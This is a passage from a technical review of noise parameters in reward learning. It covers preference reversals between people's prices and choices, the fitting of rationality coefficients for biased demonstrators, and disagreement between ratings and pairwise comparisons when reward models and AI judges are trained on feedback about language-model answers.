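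If noise caused the standard reversals, they should be much rarer among consistent people. Collins and James divided their participants at the median α from the joint fit. With prices, the less consistent half made standard reversals in 53% of pairs and nonstandard ones in 7%, compared with 37% and 0.7% for the more consistent half. The more consistent half therefore made fewer reversals, but a larger share of them were standard. Part of the difference in how often the two halves reversed is circular, because reversals themselves lower a person's joint α.

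### Repeating the choices

Loomes and Pogrebna tested whether reversals would survive if every answer were a choice. In their first experiment, 101 people chose eight times between a 70% chance of £15 and a 30% chance of £40. They also chose four times between each bet and each of nine sums of money from £4 to £12. These questions were mixed in random order with many others. A bet's value to a person is the sum at which she chooses the bet half the time, a definition that already allows for noise.

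People took the safe bet in 83% of the direct choices, and their choices implied median values of just over £9 for the safe bet and £7 for the long shot. Only 10 of the 101 people usually chose one bet while their other choices implied a higher value for the other bet. This result supports the idea that a single noisy preference underlies choices, and weakens the explanation that people's underlying preferences are cyclic. The large conflicts appeared in the second experiment, when people stated values directly.

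Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had reached a similar conclusion in 1990. According to Loomes and Pogrebna, the three attributed perhaps 5% to 10% of the effect to circular preferences and most of the rest to overpricing of the long shot. Loomes and Pogrebna object that payments in that study depended only on which bet had the higher price, so participants had no reason to state exact values. In their own data, people overvalued safe bets too, relative to their choices.

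How the questions are arranged may matter more than their form. Shi and colleagues also measured values by having participants choose between a bet and a sum of money, yet 43% of them made a standard reversal. Their computer presented one bet at a time and narrowed the range after each answer, while Loomes and Pogrebna mixed questions about different bets and repeated them. A series of choices that closes in on a value may work much like naming a price. This is a guess, because the studies also differed in other ways, including the bets and the participants.

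### When people know that they are unsure

In most noise models, people do not notice their own inconsistency. Shi and colleagues tested whether 175 students knew when they had no clear preference. In one part, students could pay ¥0.10 to choose between a bet and a sum of money, or let the computer choose at random for free. Someone with a clear preference should pay, but 78% left at least one decision to the computer. The range of sums over which they did so was on average ¥1.35 wide for the safe bet and ¥4.74 wide for the long shot. This supports the noise theorists' view that long shots are harder to value.

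However, doubt about the bets' values did not predict which students reversed. For 56 students, the ranges for the two bets overlapped, so either bet might have been worth more to them. Half of these students made a standard reversal, compared with 40% of the other 119, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers then simulated the experiment a million times under each of several noise models. One model had the same form as Bradley-Terry, with utility in place of reward and a rationality coefficient η. With the same η for choices and valuations, reversals of either kind occurred in 13% to 26% of cases, compared with 47.5% in the real experiment. Standard reversals were at most about three times as common as nonstandard ones, whereas the real ratio was over nine. With separate estimates of η for choices and valuations, the simulations gave about 42% reversals and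 a ratio of about 3.5.

The estimates of η cast doubt on this apparent success for separate noise parameters. The mean η was about 11 for valuations and −0.24 for choices. A negative η means that a person usually chose the bet with the lower utility under the model, which no amount of random error would produce. Shi and colleagues gave every student the sample's average attitude to risk, so some negative values may come from students with unusual tastes, and others from a mode effect. In both cases, a parameter meant for noise has captured a difference in preference. A pooled model that requires β to be positive could not have fitted these choices in the same way.

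### How people arrive at an answer

Psychologists have looked for the cause of preference reversals in how people work out their answers. Experiments from the late 1980s recorded which parts of a bet people looked at on a computer screen, and for how long. People chose much faster than they priced or rated. They often compared the two bets directly when choosing, but considered them one after the other when pricing or rating. To price or rate a bet, they often started from a number in it that suited the answer scale and adjusted from there. These starting points, and the attention people gave to prizes and probabilities, were strongly related to how often people reversed their preferences. The experiments also found reversals between prices and ratings, which became significantly rarer when the researchers manipulated the starting point.

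Using different methods does not necessarily imply different rewards, since two methods could reach the same answer with different amounts of error. The effect of starting points is harder to explain by noise alone, because regularly adjusting too little from a starting point shifts the average answer. In 2005, Johnson and Busemeyer combined the two ideas in a model where people search noisily for a sum equal in value to the bet and start the search higher for long shots. Loomes and Pogrebna found that even this model, as Johnson and Busemeyer had applied it, could not adequately fit their data.

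## Fitting a rationality coefficient to people with systematic biases

When Shi and colleagues fitted separate noise parameters to choices and valuations, the fit improved but the parameters became hard to interpret. Someone building a robot may care less about what β means than about whether the robot does what the person wants. Ghosal and colleagues asked the more practical question of whether, when people have biases that the model leaves out, fitting β to their behaviour still helps a robot learn a better reward than leaving it at 1.

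Their test world was a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours. A reward assigns a value to each colour, and a route earns the value of every tile it crosses. A person can tell the robot about the reward in three ways. Each is a noisy choice of the kind that Jeon and colleagues described, with its own β:

- In a demonstration, the person steers through the grid and chooses a move at each step. A move counts for its own reward plus what the person can expect to collect afterwards.
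- In a comparison, the person picks the better of two routes.
- With a stop command, the person sees the robot's planned route and picks the step at which it should end. A step counts for the reward collected up to that point.

### Calibration on a known reward

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave each simulated person a reward, collected feedback about it, and chose the β that made the feedback most probable. Because the reward was known, they could separate β from the reward's scale. Suppose a person compares 20 pairs of routes, the better route in each pair is worth one unit more, and the person picks it 16 times. The best-fitting β is log(16/4), or about 1.39.

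The researchers used four randomly chosen calibration rewards and asked for feedback five times on each. Then they gave the person a new reward, which the robot had to infer from five more pieces of feedback. When the simulated people followed the noisy-choice model, the fitted β was off by about 0.05 on average for all three kinds of feedback.

The result was scored by regret, which is 0 for a robot that earns as much as it would with the true reward and 1 for one that does no better than moving at random. For very erratic people, the fitted β gave much lower regret than the default β of 1, and about the same regret as the true β.

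Calibration requires people to adopt a reward that isn't their own. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult outside an experiment and say they chose the method for its simplicity. In practice, one could also estimate β from feedback about an unknown reward by averaging over the possible rewards.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

In these simulations, assuming too high a β raised regret considerably, whereas assuming too low a β barely affected it. Ghosal and colleagues offer three propositions to explain the asymmetry.

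The first is that if a person always picks the best option, the true reward is among the most probable rewards, whatever β the robot assumes. The proof shows only that the person's choice is the best one under the true reward, and another reward may make the same choice even more probable. If the thriller is really half a star better than the comedy and the MovieLens member picks it, the true reward gives her choice a probability of 0.62 at β = 1, while a reward that puts the thriller a full star ahead gives it 0.73. Still, at any β, the true reward makes a best choice at least as probable as a random pick would.

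The second proposition is that a higher β makes the robot more confident. At β = 0 the feedback carries no information, so every reward stays as probable as before. As β approaches infinity, only rewards under which the person's choice was optimal remain possible. The proof covers these two extremes but not every value between them.

Third, if a person mistakenly picks an option that is worse than the best one by g, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most exp(−β·g), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows.

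The two-film example shows how these effects combine. Suppose again that the thriller is half a star better. With β = 1, the log-probability of a correct choice under the true reward is −0.47 and that of a mistake is −0.97, so a mistake lowers the true reward's log-likelihood about twice as much as a correct choice does. With β = 10, the log-probabilities are −0.007 and −5.007, and a mistake lowers it over 700 times as much. Correct choices then barely affect the fit, and the robot chooses the reward that best explains the mistakes.

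Underestimating β also causes errors that regret does not measure. Ghosal and colleagues found that the estimated values of the colours were further from the true values with a default β that was too low than with the fitted β. The robot still behaved well because different rewards can lead to the same best route.

The advice to guess a low β also applies most clearly when a model learns from only one kind of feedback. In a model that combines comparisons and ratings, lowering β for comparisons gives the ratings more influence, which is harmful if the ratings are less reliable.

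### Short-sighted, peak-focused and over-optimistic people

Ghosal and colleagues then simulated people who made systematic errors. They took the bias models from *Human irrationality* (2021), which represents each bias as a change in how a person works out the value of a move.

A short-sighted person discounts the future too heavily. With a discount factor of 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value. A peak-focused person gives too much weight to the most intense moments, and in the extreme case judges a route only by its best tile. An over-optimistic person overestimates the chance that a move will turn out well, which mattered in this grid because moves sometimes did not go as intended.

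Each simulated person then chose noisily, with β = 1, according to these distorted values. The default of β = 1 therefore matched the true noise level and left out only the bias. Any gain from a different β had to come from the noise parameter compensating for that omission.

With demonstrations, fitting β lowered regret for two of the three biases, short-sightedness and peak focus. For over-optimistic people, the fitted β did no better than the default, and regret rose with the strength of the bias. Even where fitting helped, regret was often well above that achieved with an exact model of the bias. Fitting helped most clearly for a person who was both short-sighted and peak-focused, with average regret of 0.37 for the default, 0.11 for the fitted β and 0.05 for the exact model. It also helped with short-sighted and peak-focused drivers in a simple driving simulator.

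Much of the benefit seems to come from trusting the demonstrations less. For short-sighted people, lowering the default β from 1 to 0.5 closed most of the gap with the fitted β, and raising it to 5 widened the gap. A short-sighted person may walk past a valuable patch of tiles because it is too far away to attract her. The higher β is, the more strongly the robot concludes from her route that those tiles are worth little.

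The same bias can affect one kind of feedback but not another. False beliefs about where a move will lead distort a demonstration, which requires planning, but not a comparison of two routes that someone has already completed. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a robot could exploit this by asking for feedback that the bias doesn't affect. For comparisons and stop commands, they simulated only short-sightedness. Fitting β helped substantially with comparisons, but only when the short-sightedness was milder, and it made little difference with stop commands.

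### When a fitted β fails

Calibration could fail in two ways. The β that fits a biased person's behaviour under one reward might not fit the same person's behaviour under another. Even with a β that fits, the true reward might predict the person's behaviour no better than other rewards do.

To test the first possibility, Ghosal and colleagues calculated the best-fitting β for each of many rewards, as if they had unlimited demonstrations. The values varied much more across rewards for over-optimistic people than for short-sighted people, whose values were similar enough that a β from calibration should carry over to a new reward.

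For the second, the researchers fixed the true reward and measured how far the biased person's behaviour was from the behaviour that the noisy-choice model predicts under each candidate reward. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Fitting β tended to work when the divergence varied widely between candidates and failed when it was about the same for all of them, because the robot then couldn't use the behaviour to tell the candidates apart.

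A close fit did not guarantee success. With a discount factor of 0.1, the best β hardly varied between rewards and the model matched the behaviour almost perfectly, but the fitted β did worse than the exact model of the bias because nearly every reward matched the behaviour that closely. In the extreme case of a person who moved entirely at random, β = 0 would fit her exactly under any reward, so we could learn nothing from her behaviour about what she wanted. With very strong optimism or pessimism, the candidate rewards were again equally far from the behaviour, but none fitted well.

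For peak-focused people too, a stable β wasn't enough to make fitting work well. Their best-fitting β varied little between rewards at every strength of the bias, but fitting did relatively poorly at some of the strengths where β varied least. A modeller who checks only whether β is stable, or only whether the model predicts behaviour well, could therefore miss the failure.

### Choosing which feedback to ask for

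A robot that can ask for several kinds of feedback also needs β to decide which kind to request. Ghosal and colleagues had the robot request the feedback it expected to reduce its uncertainty about the reward the most. That choice depends on how reliable it expects each answer to be.

Demonstrations, in which a person chooses among all possible routes, were the most informative kind of feedback only when the person was fairly rational. When all three kinds of feedback had the same low β, comparisons were more informative. The researchers explain this with a toy example in which most options reveal little about the reward. An erratic demonstrator will often choose one of those, whereas a comparison can be limited to the two most informative options. This undermines the common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons.

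In the main test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop commands, and the default was 1 for all three. Ghosal and colleagues separately varied the β values the robot used to choose questions and those it used to interpret answers. Having the right values mattered more for choosing questions, because the default β was too low for comparisons and did real harm by making them look far less useful than they were.

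The result changed when the default was 10 and the true values were 1, 0.5 and 0.1. Demonstrations were the most reliable mode, and the robot mostly asked for them even with the wrong values. It then treated them as more reliable than they were, so the right values mattered more for interpreting feedback.

### A study with seven people

Ghosal and colleagues also ran the calibration with seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each participant gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. The value of each colour stayed on the screen throughout. The researchers fitted β to the feedback on four rewards, used that β to infer the fifth, and repeated this with each reward in turn, for a total of 35 trials.

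The demonstrations were hard by design. The grid advanced six times a second, and anyone who didn't press a key kept sliding in the same direction. For comparisons, participants had unlimited time and could see how many steps of each route fell on each colour.

Fitting β instead of using the default of 1 improved the reward inferred from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The gain was largest when the robot chose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001). These p-values may overstate the certainty because each person contributed five trials, which were probably not independent.

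The study is good evidence that one default β is a poor choice when one task is much harder than the other. It is weaker evidence about the member and her films, because participants were pursuing a goal they could read off the screen. The fitted β therefore measured their skill at the controls and at adding up tiles, not how consistently they reported their own tastes.

The experiments also did not include ratings. The simulated people had biases, but each acted on the same reward in every mode, so a conflict like the one Collins and James found between people's prices and choices could not occur.

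### How far a wrong model can mislead

*Human irrationality* compared robots that knew a simulated person's bias with robots that assumed an unbiased person with a β of 10. The wrong assumption did far more harm than the biases themselves. In one example, a person who looked only a few steps ahead went to a poor reward nearby because she did not see a better one further off. The robot concluded that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one. The high β may explain part of this harm, since Ghosal and colleagues found that a lower β limits the damage from short-sightedness.

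Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that, with unlimited demonstrations, an error in β alone changes only the scale of the learned reward, which still ranks every possible way of behaving correctly. The harm that Ghosal and colleagues found from overestimating β is therefore a problem of limited data, and their robot had only five pieces of feedback about each new reward. A pooled model is less robust to such errors. If demonstrations reveal the value of red and blue tiles while comparisons reveal the value of green and yellow ones, an error in one β rescales half of the reward relative to the other half and can change the ranking.

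Errors about foresight or about the consequences of actions are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where they rank all behaviour identically, to 1, where they rank it in opposite orders. If the model is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about where actions lead, nothing guarantees a distance below 0.5 between the learned reward and the true one. A robot makes these errors when it overlooks a person's short-sightedness or optimism.

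This happens because some changes to a reward don't affect behaviour. For example, a change could add a large bonus for entering a room and a later penalty for leaving it, set to cancel exactly at the person's own discount factor, so together they don't change what the person does. At a slightly different discount factor they no longer cancel, and if the bonus is large enough, the difference can outweigh the rest of the reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the result about consequences to a wider class of models.

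These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that limiting the set of possible rewards might avoid them. Ghosal and colleagues' rewards depended only on the colour of a tile, which left little room for bonuses attached to particular places. This may partly explain why fitting β worked despite short-sightedness in their study. Allowing for noise also has some value in theory. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the noisy-choice model is robust to many kinds of misspecification, while a model that assumes perfect choices is robust to none.

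Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too prove that a very small bias can produce a very large error in the reward, but their construction places the bias at exactly the actions that the robot happens to observe, which is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove that

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between real and assumed behaviour

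The constant c is the minimum curvature of an action's log-probability as the reward changes. When many rewards predict nearly the same behaviour, c is close to zero and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Ghosal and colleagues' method failed in such a case. Hong and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that exactly one reward fits the data best.

The researchers also collected demonstrations from ten people who steered a simulated spacecraft to a landing pad. The participants tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the researchers moved the assumed behaviour step by step from near-perfect piloting towards what the participants actually did. They found no sign that small errors in the assumed behaviour caused very large errors in the reward.

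### Later tests of β

Overestimating and underestimating β also had unequal effects in a different method of inference. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) simulated demonstrators at four levels of rationality, from random to optimal, and paired each with four assumed values of β. They compared how much probability the demonstrator and the trained model gave to the best move. With few demonstrations, the model did best when it assumed a β below the true one. With up to 15 demonstrations, the accuracy of β mattered more, although a slight underestimate still seemed safer than an overestimate. This fits the theory that β matters mainly as a guard against inferring too much from a few answers.

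A low β does not protect against labeling errors when most labels are wrong in the same way. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained language models on questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and three out of four simulated labels marked the wrong one as better. On the larger of two datasets, a model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training and about 1.7% of the time afterward, whether β was fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.

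No shared β could have prevented this, because any positive value gives the higher reward to the answer that most labels favour. Horter and colleagues instead set β separately for every label. A second language model estimated how likely it was that the preferred answer reflected a bias, and they set β lower the more likely this was. In the Bradley-Terry model, one correct label outweighs three wrong ones if its β is more than three times theirs. The trained model answered correctly 67.6% of the time.

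In this method, β reflects outside information about which answers to believe, rather than how erratic people are, and the results depended on the quality of that information. For the 21 biases that the second model recognised with over 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The questions also had correct answers, unlike a choice between two films. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism.

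*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) keeps one reward but gives each of its features a separate β in each round of demonstrations. People first demonstrate a task freely, then repeat it after the robot asks them to attend to features they seemed to neglect. Those features get a high β in the second round, and the others get a low one. This keeps the method from treating a demonstrator who ignored a feature as someone who places no value on it. The high and low values of β come from tuning on simulated feedback.

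*CleanRM* (2026) uses a similar kind of calibration for likes and clicks. Error rates that vary from answer to answer generally cannot be worked out from the noisy answers alone, so the method adds a small set of answers known to be correct. These serve the same purpose as Ghosal and colleagues' known rewards.

Researchers could in principle calibrate ratings the same way, by telling people what each tile is worth, asking them to score routes, and estimating σ from the spread of the scores. The average scores would also show the link function and whether ratings depart systematically from the known reward. Simulations have begun to include ratings. *MAVRL* (2026) learns from them together with comparisons, demonstrations and stop commands, but uses hand-picked noise settings. Metz and colleagues applied one noise scheme to every type of feedback and called for studies with real people to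 find suitable values for each.

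## Ratings and comparisons of language-model answers

To train a language model on feedback, developers need a reward for every answer it might give. They collect ratings and comparisons of sample answers from paid annotators and, increasingly, from other language models. Unlike the coloured tiles in Ghosal and colleagues' grid, these answers have no known rewards that could be used to calibrate β and σ, but developers can check how well the ratings and comparisons agree.

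### How often the two modes disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) is an early study that collected both ratings and comparisons of the same answers. Alpaca-7B, a small language model, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5 then rated single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of answers to the same instruction. It saw every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. People also judged 500 of the pairs. Thirteen gave ratings and thirteen others made comparisons, with four people answering each question.

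The researchers then checked whether the comparison favoured the higher-rated answer in each pair. For the human data, they combined the judgements of three of the four people.

| Outcome for a pair | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both modes favour the same answer, or both tie | 41% | 42% |
| Only one mode ties | 45% | 49% |
| The modes favour different answers | 14% | 9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that ratings and comparisons disagree on about 60% of pairs. Most of these disagreements are ties in one mode. When both modes produced a winner, they conflicted 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5. Conflicts would be about that common if each mode were right about three quarters of the time and the errors were independent, so the rates alone are not evidence of an effect of the mode.

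The ratings were a poor guide to the comparisons. If the two had been unrelated but had the same proportions of ties, their verdicts would have matched in 33% of pairs for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, only slightly less often than they actually did. One likely reason is that the same small model wrote all the answers, so many pairs were close in quality.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, varied how close the answers were in quality. They had 13 language models judge six answers to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, the six answers came from models of very different ability, and in the hard set, one model wrote all six. GPT-5-Chat's scores for single answers agreed with its comparisons for 78% of easy pairs but only 42% of hard ones.

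In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had each judge score answers from 1 to 5 and also compare them in pairs, using 10,800 pairs of answers from both strong and weak models. Scores and comparisons conflicted for 23% of pairs when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge, 28% for GPT-4o and 37% for the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. These figures include pairs that tied in the scores or in the comparison but not in both. The disagreement rate therefore depends on the answers and how ties are treated, as well as on the judge.

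### Ties and random error

In a pooled model, two answers with the same rating can have different rewards. If a judge can give only whole points, answers worth 3.8 and 4.2 both get a 4, but a comparison can still show which is better. Rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 points, which σ can represent well enough when the ratings are spread over several categories.

According to *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), AI judges' scores cluster near the top of the scale and change with the random seed. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave identical scores to 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt. When asked to compare answers directly, GPT-5 nearly always picked a winner, and its choices recovered information lost in the tied scores. If good and excellent answers all get the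 top score, the model of the ratings needs unequal category cutoffs as well as a noise parameter σ.

Rounding probably also produced many of the ties in Bansal and colleagues' human ratings. The two answers tied in 41% of pairs, which is surprisingly high when each rating is an average of three people's scores. Bansal and colleagues describe rounding such averages to whole numbers in a related analysis, and they may have done the same here.

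Wang, Song and colleagues tried to recover the lost detail by using a 100-point scale and replacing the judge's single score with its expected score. In one of their examples on the five-point scale, the judge gives a 3 with probability 62% and a 4 with probability 38%, so the expected score is 3.38. The two changes together reduced conflicts from 23% to 15% of pairs for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28% to 23% for GPT-4o. The drop is only a rough measure of the effect of coarse scales, because expected scores also remove some random error and, since they tie less often, create new conflicts with comparisons that end in a tie.

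Repeating the same question isolates random error more directly. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) used two small OpenAI models as judges on 29 tasks. For each task, each judge compared the same two answers 50 times and rated each answer 50 times. On average, 13.6% of a judge's comparisons went against its own most common verdict. These reversals were concentrated in a few tasks. The median rate across tasks was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but eight tasks had rates over 20%.

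The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice can make a weak or nonexistent preference look real. A pooled model can instead explain the choices and the scores with one reward. If a judge picks one answer 96% of the time and scores it 0.19 points higher, a β of about 17 per point fits both.

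The order in which a judge sees two answers can also change its verdict. Feng and colleagues report that swapping the order on the hard pairs gave inconsistent verdicts from GPT-5-Chat 44% of the time. Much of the disagreement between its scores and comparisons could therefore come from the comparisons alone. If a program randomises the order, the bias favours each answer equally often, so a lower β can represent it. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's inconsistency and its disagreement with people both depend on how close two answers are in quality. A Bradley-Terry model also predicts this, because it makes choices between nearly equal rewards almost random.

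Unreliable comparisons do not explain all the disagreement between scores and comparisons. In the easy set, Gemini-2.5-Pro's scores agreed with its comparisons for 79% of pairs about factual questions but only 34% of pairs about safety, although swapping the order of the answers affected only 10% of its safety verdicts. It may have given the same score to several equally safe answers, or applied a different standard when scoring them one at a time. In either case, a model with one β and one σ for all topics would not capture this difference between topics.

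AI judges also repeat their errors. Bansal and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at a sampling temperature of zero, which removes nearly all random variation from a model's output, so 100 ratings of the same answer would have been nearly identical. GPT-3.5's errors could still look random across thousands of different answers, and a fitted σ would include them. But the fitted reward model would then wrongly treat 100 ratings of one answer as ten times as precise as a single rating.

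### Different people and different standards

In Bansal and colleagues' human study, different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so some of the disagreement between the two may have nothing to do with the mode. The researchers measured how well one person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the human ratings against the human comparisons in the same way gives about 63%, so agreement was no lower when the mode changed as well as the people. This test could still hide a moderate mode effect, because combining three people's ratings should make them more reliable than a single person's verdict.

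*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which the same people both rated and compared answers. Annotators rated two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then said which answer was better and by how much. They could reject both answers but could not declare a tie. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the strength of preference. Annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

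This high correlation probably overstates how well independent ratings and comparisons would agree. Annotators who have just given one answer a 4 and the other a 2 can easily make their comparison match. The researchers also kept only the three most similar comparisons of each pair, averaged them, and removed the 10% of pairs on which those three differed most.

People may also pay attention to different qualities when they compare answers than when they rate them singly. One instruction in Bansal and colleagues' study asked for a question of 15 to 30 words with one blank to fill in. Neither answer contained a blank. Two out of three people preferred the longer answer, and one of them said that it made a riddle out of the task while the shorter one was boring. But people who rated the answers singly gave the longer one scores of 2, 1 and 2, mainly for breaking the rules, and the shorter one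 4, 4 and 5.

It is hard to draw a general rule from such examples. According to the paper's abstract, people rate denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when they compare. In this example, the denser answer won the comparison and got the lower ratings. Length does not explain the disagreement either. In people's comparisons, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and ratings did not rise with length.

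Wang, Song and colleagues asked three AI judges separately about factual accuracy, coherence and helpfulness, and the judges' scores still conflicted with their comparisons for 46% to 52% of pairs. Weighing these three qualities differently when scoring than when comparing therefore cannot be the only reason judges conflict with themselves. The conflict rate was higher than in the main experiment, but that experiment used different questions, so the increase does not prove that asking about one quality at a time made conflicts more common.

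Feng and colleagues found some evidence that a judge's standards shift from one comparison to the next. When the judge first wrote down criteria for a question and then applied them to every pair of answers, swapping the order of the answers caused 16% less inconsistency.

Bansal and colleagues' strongest evidence for a mode effect comes from training one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, they used each model to pick the best of 64 answers written by Alpaca-7B. People then judged these picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers directly, the ratings-trained model's picks won 5.3 percentage points more often than randomly chosen answers did, and the comparison-trained model's picks won 11.2 points more often. When people rated answers one at a time, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, respectively.

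Each reward model did better when tested with the kind of feedback it was trained on. If ratings and comparisons differed only in noise, the more accurate model should have done better under both tests. The advantage under ratings is tiny, but the pattern appeared again when the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons and trained both reward models with the same loss. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, win rates against the same older model were 47.3% for the comparison-trained model and 45% for the rating-trained model under comparisons, and 42% and 46% under ratings. Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so no single difference is convincing. Together, the differences suggest that the two reward models learned partly different standards, a difference that neither β nor σ can represent.

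### How reward models combine the two signals

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained on the two kinds of feedback one after the other. They first trained a regression model to predict helpfulness ratings by minimising squared error. They then used it as the starting point for a Bradley-Terry model and trained that on comparisons with the loss

−m·log[1 / (1 + exp(−[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]))]

where m is 1 for a slight preference, 2 for a clear one and 3 for a strong one. A strong preference therefore counts as much as three slight ones, but β stays at 1 for all of them.

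On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better, the regression model scored 93.0 and a Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7. A model combining the two methods scored 93.7, a small gain of roughly 20 test pairs over the regression model. An extra step that exaggerated the changes from the second stage of training raised the score to 94.1, the best result on the public leaderboard at the time.

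This method does not account for the noise in each type of feedback. The ratings and comparisons never appear in the same loss, so their relative influence depends on how far the second stage moves the model from where the first left it. The second stage moved it so far that the ratings, which had given the model a useful start, no longer fixed the scale of reward. The ratings ran from 0 to 4, but the final model gave the benchmark answers rewards between −33.5 and 2.65.

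The researchers also left out the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero, because they considered those labels unreliable. An estimate of β from the remaining pairs would be too high, since many of the closest decisions are missing.

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses only comparisons, not ratings, to train a reward model that scores answers individually. The reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of an answer, using criteria it generates for each prompt, and ends it with a score. During training, it writes several assessments of each answer in a pair. An assessment of the chosen answer earns a reward if its score is above the rejected answer's average score, and an assessment of the rejected answer earns one if its score is below the chosen answer's average.

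Averaging reduces random variation in the model's own scores, but the method has no noise parameter for either mode. It also requires the scores to agree with the comparisons, so it cannot learn that people would rate the two answers in the opposite order. Jian and colleagues compared the method with Bradley-Terry models they trained on the same data. With the smaller of two base models, it scored lower on RewardBench (84.3 against 86.3) but higher on RMBench (78.7 against 70.3), which varies the style of the answers. It therefore seems possible to train a good scorer without ratings, although the results don't show whether its scores match the ones people would give.

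Katoch and colleagues do put both modes into one likelihood, with the fixed weight of 0.5 on each. Their formula for comparisons adds several sources of bias to the difference in reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B) + γ + λ(A) − λ(B)]))

Here γ is the advantage of appearing first, and λ is the judge's favouritism towards a model, for example one from the same company. The tests also include a term for the length of the answers. Each judge's severity appears only in the formula for ratings, since it cancels out in a comparison.

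The researchers fitted the model to GPT-4's judgments of chatbot answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. GPT-4's estimated favouritism towards models from its own family was 0.411, enough to give such a model a 60% chance of beating an equally good rival. The estimated position bias was −0.165, but its 95% interval, from −0.253 to 0.076, includes zero, even though the researchers treat the bias as confirmed. They also report that the correction raised the rewards of affiliated models the most, which is puzzling because removing favouritism should lower them.

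These terms represent biases. The noise in each mode stays fixed, so fitting the model cannot reveal that ratings are, for example, twice as noisy as comparisons. In simulations with 30 language models, the joint model needed fewer judgments to recover the true ranking than simple win rates or average scores. Those baselines also lacked the bias corrections, so the simulations do not show how much of the gain came from pooling.

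### Noise parameters for judges

Models that estimate a separate noise level for each judge are now common, but they usually cover only one type of feedback. For example, the rater-quality model in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* was tested on a set of image comparisons from people not screened for reliability. It correctly ranked the undistorted original first, while two earlier Bradley-Terry models did not. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, estimate rewards together with each worker's competency. Their method remained accurate despite spammers, who answer without regard to quality, and adversarial workers, who try to mislead.

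Noise is easier to estimate for each judge than for each mode because there are more judges to compare. If nine judges prefer one answer and the tenth keeps preferring the other, the model can attribute the difference to the tenth judge's noise. With only two modes, choices and ratings, there is no majority to show which one is wrong.

Judge-specific noise parameters also cannot reveal a bias that all judges share. Suppose ten judges favour lively answers when they compare and obedient ones when they rate. They agree with each other within each mode, so a model fitted to only their comparisons or only their ratings will estimate that all ten are highly reliable. If noise parameters vary only by mode, careful and careless judges in the same mode have equal influence.

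A model could give every judge both a β and a σ, but only if each judge gave many ratings and many comparisons. Bansal and colleagues' human data would not be enough, because no person gave both. Such data is easy to collect from AI judges, since a program can ask the same judge to rate and compare the same answers 50 times, as Yagubyan did.

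## Telling noise from disagreement, and modelling the disagreement

The simplest test for a mode effect is to have an AI judge answer the same question 50 times in each mode, because averaging the answers removes most of the random error. People are harder to test this way because they remember their answers. Loomes and Pogrebna addressed this by scattering the repeats among many other questions, and most of their participants still favoured different bets in the two modes.

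Repeating questions about a single pair only exposes a mode effect that is large enough to reverse the order of the two items. With many items, correlations can expose smaller ones. Call the correlation between two rounds of answers in the same mode its reliability. If errors are independent and the link functions are straight lines, then

correlation between modes = correlation between the underlying scores × √(reliability of one mode × reliability of the other)

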